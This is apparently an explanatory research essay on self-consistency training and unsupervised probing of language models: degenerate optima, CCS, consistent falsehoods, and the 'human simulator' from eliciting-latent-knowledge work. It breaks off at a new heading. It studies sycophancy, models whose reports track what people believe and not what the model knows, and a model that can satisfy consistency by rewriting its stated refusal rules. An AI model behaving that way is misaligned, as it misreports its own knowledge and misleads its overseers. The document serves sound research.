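# Consistent falsehoods and degenerate optima of self-consistency objectives

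## What self-consistency training rewards and what it leaves out

A self-consistency objective trains a language model by rewarding answers that agree with one another. The training may compare the model's answers to a statement and its negation, to related questions, to the same question sampled repeatedly, or to differently worded versions of one prompt. It usually doesn't include the correct answers, which saves the expense of labeling but also allows unintended solutions. A model can score perfectly by giving the same empty answer to everything, or by holding false beliefs that never contradict each other.

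### From single answers to sets of answers

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible answer y. Its reply is usually sampled from this distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Supervised fine-tuning makes example answers supplied by developers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The examples for fine-tuning may be gold labels, which are answers that a source outside the model (an answer key, a proof, an observed outcome) has established as right, or pseudo-labels, which are answers the model itself produced.

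Both methods normally score one answer at a time. In *Position*, a paper that first appeared in March, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at MIT, trace a class of failures to this practice. In their running example, one user suggests that the flavouring MSG is safe, and the model agrees that it is totally safe. Another user suggests that MSG is harmful, and the model agrees that one should not eat too much of it. Each reply can pass when scored alone, so only comparing the two reveals sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is false.

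Their remedy is to score sets of answers. Take related prompts x₁ to xₙ, draw one answer yᵢ for each, and let a function φ measure how well the whole set fits together. Training then tries to make the expected score as large as possible:

E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ], with each yᵢ drawn from p(· | xᵢ)

In the simplest version, φ equals 0 for a consistent set and −1 for an inconsistent one. It is defined using two relations, R among the prompts and S among the answers, and a set is inconsistent only when R holds and S does not. For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts ask the same question and differ only in the opinion the user reveals, and S holds when the two answers mean the same thing.

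*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) expresses the same idea as a distance between a model's outputs, or its internal states, under two perturbations of one prompt. Training should make this distance small. The negative of the distance is a φ. Neither formula has a term for the right answer.

Different choices of φ give the main families of method:

- A loss on probabilities penalises a model when its probabilities for a statement and for the negation fail to add up to one.
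- Logical constraints cover further relations between statements, such as implication: a model that accepts that something is a swallow should accept that it is a bird.
- A search for coherent labels marks a whole batch of statements true or false and looks for the marking in which each label is easiest to predict from the rest.
- A majority-vote reward pays every sampled answer that matches the model's most frequent answer to that question.
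- Invariance training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant cues. In one version the model answers a clean prompt, and fine-tuning then makes it give that same answer when the prompt also contains, say, the user's mistaken guess. Another version matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts.

### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is false. Agreement proves nothing.

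*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models by looking for contradictions in their outputs, since contradictory outputs can't all be correct. Suppose a forecasting model had given Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. A team must get past the group stage to win the cup, so at least one forecast is wrong. We could tell this before the first match, though not which forecast is wrong. Changing the second figure to 60% removes the contradiction, but both figures may still be far off. Forecasts of 1% and 2% would also have passed the check.

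Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights cannot change who is winning. Yet on 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, moved by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. These discrepancies are certainly errors, and a beginner could find them without understanding the positions. But an engine that rated every position a draw would pass this check and the study's three others.

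*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's consistency separately from its accuracy. The model compares every pair in a set, for instance which of two people was born first, and the score estimates the smallest share of answers that would have to change for them all to fit a single order. If that order is replaced with the true one, the same formula gives the ordinary error rate. A model that had the order exactly backwards would therefore score 0% on inconsistency and 100% on error. The paper gives the example of a coherent world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

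Real models sometimes repeat their mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three further answers to each question. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all the samples agreed with the wrong answer. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors. Seventeen errors are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that unanimous falsehoods occur on ordinary questions. Agreement was still somewhat informative. The probability that a correct answer had more agreement behind it than a wrong one was about 0.77 for one model and 0.79 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement can therefore be evidence of correctness, but its strength depends on how the errors arise, which cannot be determined from agreement alone.

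### The smallest example

We can ask a model whether a statement s, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", is true, and whether its negation is true. Exactly one of them is, so the four possible patterns of answers score as follows.

| Answer on s | Answer on not-s | Consistent? | Right answers if s is true | Right answers if s is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | no | 1 | 1 |
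| yes | no | yes | 2 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 2 |

A model that affirms both is right on exactly one of the two, whatever the facts about Australia. Once training has removed the contradiction, the model is right on both or on neither. Let q be the share of contradictions that training resolves toward the truth. On the pairs that used to contradict each other, average accuracy goes from 1/2 to q. If such pairs make up a share c of the test set, and training leaves the other pairs alone, accuracy over the whole set changes by

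c × (q − 1/2)

Self-consistency training improves accuracy only if it resolves contradictions toward the truth more than half the time. If it does so exactly half the time (q = 1/2), the model becomes perfectly consistent but no more accurate.

Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find, even as average accuracy improves. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 200 of 1,000 pairs and q is 0.6. After training, it is right on both members of 120 of those pairs and wrong on both members of the other 80. Accuracy over all 2,000 answers rises by two percentage points. Before training, a consistency check would have flagged all 200 pairs as containing an error. Now it flags none, although 80 of them are consistent falsehoods, false answers that the model gives stably across related questions.

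The objective does not determine q, because φ gives the same score to both ways of resolving a contradiction. The model's prior leaning on the question, the data, or the details of the procedure break the tie. The number of ties grows quickly as statements are added. Ten unrelated statements and their negations allow 2²⁰ patterns of yes and no, a little over a million. Consistency rules out all but 1,024 of these. All 1,024 get a perfect score, although 1,023 of them contain falsehoods.

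### Truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and calibration

Whether consistency training works depends on which property it is meant to improve, and the candidates are easy to confuse. *Truthful AI* (2021), a study of standards for what AI systems assert, defines three. A system is truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and undeluded if whatever it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. But a system with no beliefs and no statements satisfies all three definitions, so even the goals themselves have a trivial solution. Honesty has a second loophole, because a system that would gain by stating a falsehood can stay honest by coming to believe it.

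Accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. A model that never answers makes no false statements, but its accuracy is zero.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use consistency to decide whether a model holds a belief. They ask the model a question neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and count the answer as a belief only if it stays the same. If it varies, they record "no belief". They then pressure the model to state something false, and count a lie if its statement departs from its belief. By this test, a model that stably believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure is honest but mistaken. Training that made wavering answers consistent would therefore create beliefs, true or false, where they would previously have recorded none. They also found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose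 with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). *CALIBER* (2026) points out that calibration has its own degenerate optimum, in which a model states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If it gets 70 questions in 100 right and says "70%" each time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help identify the 30 wrong answers. Pres and colleagues count calibration as a kind of self-consistency, between a model's stated confidence and its success rate over repeated samples, and they note that measuring the success rate requires an outside source of truth. Without one, a developer could only match confidence to how often the model repeats an answer, and a model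 that gave the same wrong answer every time would learn to report complete certainty.

### The case for training on consistency

Pres and colleagues observe that developers have probably almost exhausted the data they can easily obtain, while sycophancy and factual inconsistency persist. Relations between answers provide more training signal, often without outside ground truth. They are also easier to specify than answers. A developer with no settled view on MSG can still require that both users get the same answer. Checking whether two replies agree is easier than writing the right reply, so a language model can do the checking at scale. Pres and colleagues expect the objection that this only moves the difficulty into choosing φ. They reply that choosing φ is the more tractable problem, which seems right for consistency, but choosing φ does not help with q.

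Another argument comes from the settings Fluri and colleagues tested: positions judged by superhuman chess engines, events that have not happened yet, and contested legal decisions. Human checkers cannot supply gold labels in these settings, but they can still recognise a broken rule. However, Fluri and colleagues used the rules to find errors, whereas training rewards a model for removing violations, which it can do without correcting the errors behind them.

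Consistency training can recover a truth that nobody labelled. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a model to imitate flips of 100 biased coins. For half the coins the model also learned the bias as a number, and for the other half it had only the flips. They then took 40 of the flips-only coins and rewarded the model for stating a bias that fitted its own simulated flips. On those coins, the R² between stated and true biases rose from −0.40, which is worse than always guessing the average, to 0.60. On ten coins kept out of this training it reached 0.63, compared with 0.69 for a model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 directly. The method worked because the model had learned to simulate flips from data generated by the true biases, and consistency training changed only the stated number.

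If the objective fixes neither a model's stated rules nor its behaviour, training can make them consistent by changing either one. The same experimenters compared a model's stated rules for refusing harmful requests with its actual behaviour. When training changed the rules to fit the behaviour, an outside model's success in predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When training changed the behaviour to fit the rules, the failure rate on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. A model that breaks its own rule can gain the same φ by starting to refuse or by changing the rule to say that it complies. Both changes help someone auditing the model, but only starting to refuse reduces harmful answers.

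In their position paper, Pres and colleagues warn that "degenerate fixed points" may satisfy a consistency measure while the outputs are unhelpful or undesirable, such as those of a model so cautious that it never says enough to contradict itself. They advise against training on consistency alone. They suggest either combining it with standard objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or applying it as a late refinement with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They also say that consistent behaviour does not by itself guarantee honesty, and that they do not want perfectly consistent models. In the version published in August, they more explicitly recommend pairing φ with a loss on ground-truth data or rewards "to prevent trivial solutions".

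These safeguards do different things. A reward for specific answers rules out a model that says nothing, but a model can still earn the full reward with detailed, coherent falsehoods. A penalty for drift keeps the trained model close to the original, so it also preserves the original's errors. Only the ground-truth term can favour the true set of answers over an equally consistent false one, but it requires some of the labelling that the method was meant to avoid.

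## Probability losses: trivial solutions and features other than truth

The problem of degenerate optima first appeared in losses on probabilities, where a loss is a score that training is designed to minimize. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to answer yes-no questions without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add to one. A year later, other researchers proved that answers unrelated to truth can satisfy this rule perfectly.

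Burns and colleagues avoided labels because a model that learns by imitating people may repeat their mistakes, and a model that learns from human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect. They hoped that such a model still represents internally which statements are true, and that few of its other features are consistent under negation, so that a search for consistency would find the model's representation of truth.

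### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

CCS trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. It does not change the model's weights. CCS takes as input a list of yes-no questions q₁ to qₙ.

1. **Contrast pairs.** Write each question out twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true and the other false.
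2. **Activations.** Run the model on both texts and record the activation vectors φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) at the last word.
3. **Normalisation.** The most obvious difference between the two vectors is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, subtract from every Yes vector the mean of all Yes vectors, and from every No vector the mean of all No vectors: φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.
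4. **Probe.** Compute p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b), where θ is a direction in activation space, b is a number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Treat p(x) as the probability that text x is true.
5. **Training.** Choose θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over the questions:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

6. **Prediction.** Average the two estimates of "yes", p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))], and answer yes if the result is above 0.5.

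In its first tests, across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. (The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because it had already been trained on most of the test datasets.) Burns and colleagues also placed absurd questions and answers before the prompt, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. With this prefix, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed able to recover knowledge from the model even when its answers were wrong, though a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the strangeness of the prompt may explain the drop better than imitation of falsehoods does.

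### Scoring the degenerate solutions by hand

We write the probe's outputs for one question as a pair, with the probability of the Yes text first. The table gives the average loss over a list of questions for five patterns of output.

| Probe outputs | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) on every question | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | confidence loss |
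| (0, 0) on every question | 1 | 0 | 1 | consistency loss |
| (1, 0) on every question | 0 | 0 | 0 | normalisation |
| the truth: (1, 0) if the answer is yes, (0, 1) if it is no | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| the truth reversed: (0, 1) if the answer is yes, (1, 0) if it is no | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

Without the confidence loss, a probe could achieve zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every text. The confidence loss adds a penalty of 0.25 for this, but it also penalises justified uncertainty. A probe that outputs (0.8, 0.2) is consistent but still has a confidence loss of 0.2² = 0.04, and only a fully certain output reduces this to zero. The confidence loss therefore assumes that every question has a definite answer and that the model can identify it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens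 when this assumption fails by mixing solutions to school maths problems with normative political claims, which ought to get middling scores. No method they tried handled the mixture reliably.

A probe that rejects both texts has a confidence loss of 0, because its smaller output is 0, but a consistency loss of 1. This penalty is based on the assumption that exactly one of the two texts is true, which is reasonable for "Are cats mammals?" but doubtful for a vague question or one with a false premise.

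Both losses are zero for a probe that outputs (1, 0) every time, meaning it answers yes to everything. Normalisation rules this out by subtracting the mean from the Yes vectors and from the No vectors separately. The Yes vectors then average to zero, so the average of θᵀφ̃(x⁺) + b over all the questions is b, and the same is true for the No vectors. The probe can't answer yes to everything because b would have to be positive to put every Yes text above 0.5 and negative to put every No text below 0.5. If a developer applied the two losses directly to a model's stated probabilities, there would be no normalisation step, and answering yes to everything would still be a perfect solution.

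Normalisation works only if the questions have a mix of answers. Suppose the activations contain a perfect truth signal, +a for a true text and −a for a false one, and the correct answer is yes for 99% of the questions. Before normalisation, the truth signal separates the Yes text from the No text by 2a on every question, in one direction or the other. After normalisation, the gap is only 0.04a on the yes questions, and 3.96a in the opposite direction on the rest. If every correct answer is yes, the gap is zero everywhere, and normalisation has removed the truth signal along with the trivial solution. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which required knowing the labels. Someone looking for malicious code can't balance a dataset this way, since nearly all the available examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues built training sets of computer commands that were 50%, 99% or 100%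 safe, and sets of maths solutions with a varying share of correct ones. Existing methods did significantly worse when the sets were unbalanced.

The procedure does not rule out a probe that swaps true and false. Burns and colleagues scored their probes both as trained and with the answers flipped, then reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that got every question wrong would have counted as perfect. Choosing between the two scores uses the labels, but only to make one binary choice per dataset.

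### Any yes/no feature reaches zero loss

With the trivial solutions gone, there remain solutions that respond to the question but track something other than its answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that these include every yes/no feature a question can have. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance 1 if the question contains an even number of letters. Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Its losses are:

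L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

And its prediction is:

p̃ = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

So the probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers report whether the number of letters is even.

Real probes never reach zero loss, because σ only approaches 0 and 1, but a second theorem largely rules out the possibility that the truth has a slightly lower loss than other features. Replacing both outputs p with 1 − p on any set of questions leaves a trained probe's loss unchanged. A probe that tracks the truth with a loss of 0.05 therefore has a counterpart with the same loss for every other pattern of answers. The theorem requires a small change to the confidence loss, which originally favored outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. For example, among probes that output one constant k for every text, the original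 loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which is smallest at k = 0.4 rather than 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues made the loss symmetric by also including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, or even that a probe of the form σ(θᵀφ̃ + b) can express them. A linear probe needs a direction in activation space that separates the questions by the relevant feature, and a model may have no such direction for the parity of letters.

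This restriction excludes very little on a small training set. An activation vector in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 components. A list of 600 questions, roughly the number Burns and colleagues used per dataset, gives 1,200 vectors, and a linear function of 4,096 numbers can generally match any 1,200 target values. It can thus fit any pattern of answers except all-yes and all-no. Most of these patterns would be useless on new questions. The concern is patterns that follow other features the model represents systematically, because those carry over to new questions just as truth would.

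### Counting the consistent assignments

The ten statements in the previous section had 1,024 consistent assignments. In general, the negation rule allows 2ⁿ assignments for n independent statements, and one of those assignments is true.

Most of the 2ⁿ consistent assignments are no better than guessing. With 100 statements, about 3% of them get 60 or more right, and fewer than one in 10,000 get 71 or more. So when CCS is right 71% of the time, the negation rule alone can't explain it, because the assignments that satisfy the rule average 50%. The rest has to come from how the model's activations are arranged.

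The negation rule also treats true and false alike. If every yes and no is swapped, each statement and its negation still get opposite answers. A rule containing "and" breaks this symmetry, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true.

| | Canberra is Australia's capital | Sydney is Australia's capital | Both statements are true | Obeys the rule for "and"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | yes | no | no | yes |
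| Every answer reversed | no | yes | yes | no |
| Another false set | no | yes | no | yes |

Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions to determine, without labels, which side of the probe corresponds to true. If the probe tracks truth and puts two statements on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so their conjunction is false. The side where the probe puts the conjunction must then be the false side. This method works only if the model represents conjunctions correctly.

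It does not rule out the last row of the table, which puts the capital in Sydney and obeys every rule. The ten statements, their negations and the 45 conjunctions of two different statements make 65 sentences, which allow 2⁶⁵ patterns of yes and no. The negation rule cuts the number to 2⁵⁵, and the rule for "and" cuts it to 2¹⁰, the same 1,024 as before. The rules determine the other 55 answers from the answers to the ten statements, but they don't restrict those ten answers. Adding "or", or longer compounds, would leave the number at 1,024. Links between the statements themselves do lower it. If one of the ten implies another, a quarter of the assignments are ruled out.

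### What the probes found

The theorems don't determine which solution training finds. Farquhar and colleagues investigated this with three language models: T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of it (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla-70B. They compared an ordinary prompt with an altered one and trained each type of probe from 50 random starting points. Besides CCS, they tried two standard methods that have no consistency term: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters. They applied both to the difference between the Yes and No vectors.

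In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The altered prompts ended in a random word, "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods (CCS, PCA and k-means) did well with the ordinary prompts but fell to 50% accuracy with the altered ones. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead of sentiment. Many of the CCS probes did too, some identifying the word with 100% accuracy, while others that differed only in their random starting values did not. A probe trained on labels still worked, so the activations still encoded the sentiment. The effect varied with the task and the model. PCA and k-means remained mostly accurate when Chinchilla had to classify texts by topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected throughout.

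Farquhar and colleagues next replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. A single mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, while the test on T5-FLAN-XXL used five. The probes may have detected the opinion itself, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matched the one in the sentence about Alice. The researchers say their results fit either explanation.

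In a subtler version, the prompt did not include Alice's view of the text being classified. It instead gave worked examples in which she answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. With Chinchilla, nearly half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies while getting other topics right. PCA and k-means mostly did not reproduce her wrong answers.

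They also tried changes of wording that a practitioner might make in good faith. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the probes did better on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths. They take this as evidence that the probes don't detect knowledge, since knowledge shouldn't depend on the wording. One could reply that the instruction leads the model to work out whether the answer is true, which Burns and colleagues had said from the start that CCS needs the model to do.

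In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) replicated this result in a similar test on Mistral-7B with a different set of tricky claims. CCS rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 76% with the longest instruction, and PCA rose from 66% to 79%. A probe trained on labels got 81% with every wording. The information was therefore equally available under the plain prompt, but the unsupervised methods were worse at finding it there.

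Their other replications gave mixed results. Random words again reduced the unsupervised probes' accuracy almost to chance, with 53% for CCS and 51% for PCA, against 94% with labels. Alice's stated opinion also lowered accuracy, but less than the original experiments suggested. With the anti-capitalist Alice, accuracy stayed high on all three models they tried. There is thus strong evidence that a conspicuous surface feature can capture a probe, but much weaker evidence that probes pick up a character's unstated beliefs.

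### Why the most prominent feature wins

If consistency doesn't select the answer, another part of the method does. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tried to identify that part by training probes on Llama-2-7B with one of the two losses removed. The table shows average accuracy over 30 random starts.

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
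|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Facts about cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Most of the method's accuracy comes from the confidence loss, which was meant to stop the probe from answering 0.5, and the consistency loss contributes little. Schouten and Bloem then blocked the 0.5 solution by other means, fixing the length of θ and discarding directions in which the data don't vary at all, but the consistency loss alone still reached only 58% to 74%. Their explanation is that activations barely vary along most directions. A probe pointing in such a direction outputs close to 0.5 for every text, so its outputs for each pair add up to about one regardless of the texts' content. The confidence loss pushes the probe toward directions with large variation,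 and in well-made contrast pairs truth is often one of these.

A line of algebra from Laurito and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Let X and Y be the positions of the Yes vector and the No vector along some direction. After normalisation both average to zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The terms E[X²] and E[Y²] are large when the probe is confident. The term −2E[XY] is large when X and Y have opposite signs, as they do when the probe is consistent. A direction that does well on the CCS losses is therefore roughly one along which the Yes–No difference varies a lot, and PCA finds such a direction directly from the data. In the original experiments, PCA scored 70.1%, about a point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

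Researchers have tried changing the loss. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced both terms with one trade-off. Along a direction of fixed length, let D be the mean squared difference between the Yes and No vectors, and M the mean squared value of their sum. Their loss is

L = λM − (1 − λ)D

The loss is small when the two vectors are far apart and roughly opposite. With the best λ, the method averaged 75.6% over four sets of activations and five datasets, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 86.7% for a probe trained on labels. But that λ was chosen using labels, so the gain isn't evidence that an unsupervised loss can do better. With λ set to imitate CCS, the average was 71.8%.

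The baseline in that study, random directions with no training, scored 63.9%. Random directions would average 50% if their signs were also random, so the extra 14 points must come from choosing whichever sign gave the higher accuracy. CCS beat chance by 21 points, and only about seven of those came from training the probe.

Fry and colleagues also advise against reading a CCS output as a probability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, they trained one probe on a model's encoder, which reads the input, and another on its decoder, which writes the reply. The encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, so selecting for low loss and high confidence would have favoured it, but it was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

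*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) introduces another variant, which requires the No vector to be the mirror image of the Yes vector. Training converges more reliably, and the resulting probes behave much like those from CCS. Schouten and Bloem later reformulated the search as an eigenproblem, which has an exact solution. They look for directions in which the sum of the two vectors is small relative to the overall variation. This removes the dependence on random starting values and gives similar accuracy. It also explains some of the failures of CCS. On datasets where the accuracy of CCS varies widely between starts, such as a set of picture descriptions where it is 71% ± 14 points, the contrast pairs do not isolate a single feature. These losses are better engineered than the original, but they still select for the biggest difference between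 the Yes and No texts, so the dataset's designer has to make sure that this difference is truth.

### The human simulator

Real datasets don't end in "Banana" and "Shed", so random words are not much of a long-term threat. The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a more serious competitor to truth. It studies how to get a model to report the information it has when people can't check the answers. One possible failure is a "human simulator", which answers each question as a person would who had seen the same evidence, even when the model has computed a different answer.

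Suppose a thief steals a diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera, and a model has worked out that the diamond is gone. A person watching the screen would say that the diamond is there, that it isn't missing, and that nobody has taken it. All three answers are false. They still obey the rules for negation, "and" and implication, as the true answers do, because each set describes a way the world could be, so no test of logic can distinguish them. Human labels can make things worse, since the people supplying them would mark the false answers as correct.

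Farquhar and colleagues expect models to contain many features of this kind. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and any coherent set of beliefs has the consistency that CCS requires. As Schouten and colleagues recount, Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that a probe might pick up how commonly people hold a belief. This feature would also be consistent, because if most people think s is true, then it is false that most people think s is false.

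Consistency might help a little because real people contradict themselves, so an exact imitation of one would incur some loss. But the simulator could eliminate that loss by resolving the contradictions while keeping the person's main errors, and this may be easier than reaching the truth.

### Cluster normalisation, further constraints and the hope that truth-like features are few

Laurito and colleagues tackled the distracting words by changing the normalisation. The gap between the two texts in a pair depends slightly on which word follows, even though a word like "Banana" appears in both and its effect should cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. This is because models seem to represent combinations of features as well as single ones. Let u be the average gap, δ the effect of the word and t the truth signal. The gap is u + δ ± t for Banana questions and u − δ ± t for Shed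 questions. Ordinary normalisation removes u and leaves ±δ ± t. If δ is bigger than t, the probe separates the texts by word instead of by truth.

Cluster normalisation sorts the questions into groups and subtracts a separate mean within each one. This removes u + δ from the Banana questions and u − δ from the Shed questions, leaving only ±t. The method forms the groups by averaging the two vectors in each pair and clustering the averages. Every pair contains one true text and one false one, so the average shouldn't depend on the answer, and neither should the grouping. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption. The method also needs both yes and no questions in every group, for the same reason that ordinary normalisation needs them in the whole dataset.

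On Mistral-7B it worked well against the random words, raising CCS from 53% to 77% and PCA from 51% to 81%. Against Alice's stated opinion it raised CCS from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%. It made no difference to the effect of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues say that it doesn't separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge, and this follows from the algebra. Clustering can remove a feature that sorts questions into recognisable groups, but a simulated person's beliefs vary from question to question, as truth does, so there is no group mean to subtract.

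Burns and colleagues proposed adding more consistency constraints. This would rule out many surface features, because there is no reason to expect a feature such as the last word of a prompt to satisfy the rule for "and". Farquhar and colleagues agree that better methods could avoid the most trivial distractors, but they doubt that further constraints would exclude the beliefs of other agents. The counting argument supports this doubt, because any coherent set of beliefs satisfies every logical constraint.

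Burns gave a different answer in a 2022 essay, which Farquhar and colleagues summarise. He granted that some other features would look like truth, but expected them to be few enough to list, after which one could pick out the model's own knowledge. This is a claim about what models contain, so the theorem doesn't refute it. Some evidence supports it. Burns and colleagues trained a CCS probe on Amazon reviews and tested it on other datasets, where it averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than probes trained on those datasets. A feature specific to product reviews probably wouldn't transfer to question answering.

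More recent tests count against it, or at least against the idea that listing the candidates would be enough. Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a collection of political statements labeled for factual correctness and, separately, for political leaning. Most unsupervised methods they applied to Llama 3.1 8B found political leaning even when the prompt was about correctness. Similarly, with online comments, the methods found toxicity instead of other properties specified in the prompt. These are ordinary features that a real dataset could easily contain. They also tried a practical form of Burns's idea, extracting several predictors and combining them in the hope that one tracked the truth. This helped in some cases but not reliably, and combining unsupervised training with labels from an easier task wasn't reliable either.

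Even without a planted distraction, the probes do poorly on some harder material. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS accuracies of 67% on school maths problems, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, with the labels used to choose the better sign and the best layer of the network. A search for labels that predict one another reached 77%, 90.9% and 68% on the same three benchmarks.

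## Logical constraints: which belief gives way in a contradiction

Many sets of answers satisfy the consistency rules, as the counting argument showed, so another criterion is needed to choose among them. Methods based on logical constraints use the model's confidence. They collect the model's ratings of many related statements, list which statements imply or exclude each other, and change the least confident answers until the whole set obeys the rules. Several experiments have raised accuracy this way, though usually with outside rules or labelled facts.

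### Finding the cheapest repair

Most of the rules are implications (if X is a dog, X has a tail) or exclusions (X can't be both a bird and a fish). Changing one of the model's answers has a cost, which grows with the model's confidence in it. Breaking a rule also has a cost. The task is to mark every statement true or false so that the total is as small as possible:

total cost = sum of the costs of changed answers + sum of the penalties for broken rules

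This is a weighted MaxSAT problem (short for maximum satisfiability), and standard programs called solvers can handle it efficiently in most practical cases.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system that bases the penalty for changing a model's answer on log-odds. If the model gives a statement probability p, the penalty is |ln(p / (1 − p))|, which is zero at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.99.

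Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains, and 0.7 to the true statement that every region of the brain is used. The two can't both be true. The penalty for giving up the myth is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the penalty for giving up the true statement is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

| "Only 10% of the brain" | "Every region is used" | Obeys the rule? | Cost |
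|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | no | penalty for the broken rule |
| true | false | yes | 0.85 |
| false | true | yes | 2.20 |
| false | false | yes | 3.05 |

If the penalty is large, the solver picks the second row. This overwrites the true belief, so nothing contradicts the myth anymore.

ConCoRD bases its penalty for breaking a rule on the probability s, assigned by a second model, that the rule holds. The penalty is −ln(1 − s), which is 3.00 when s is 0.95. With equal weight on answers and rules, the penalty is smaller than 0.85 when s is below about 0.57, and leaving the contradiction in place then gives the lowest total penalty. So in this example the true belief is kept only if the second model assigns too low a probability to a correct rule.

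### When confidence picks the right belief

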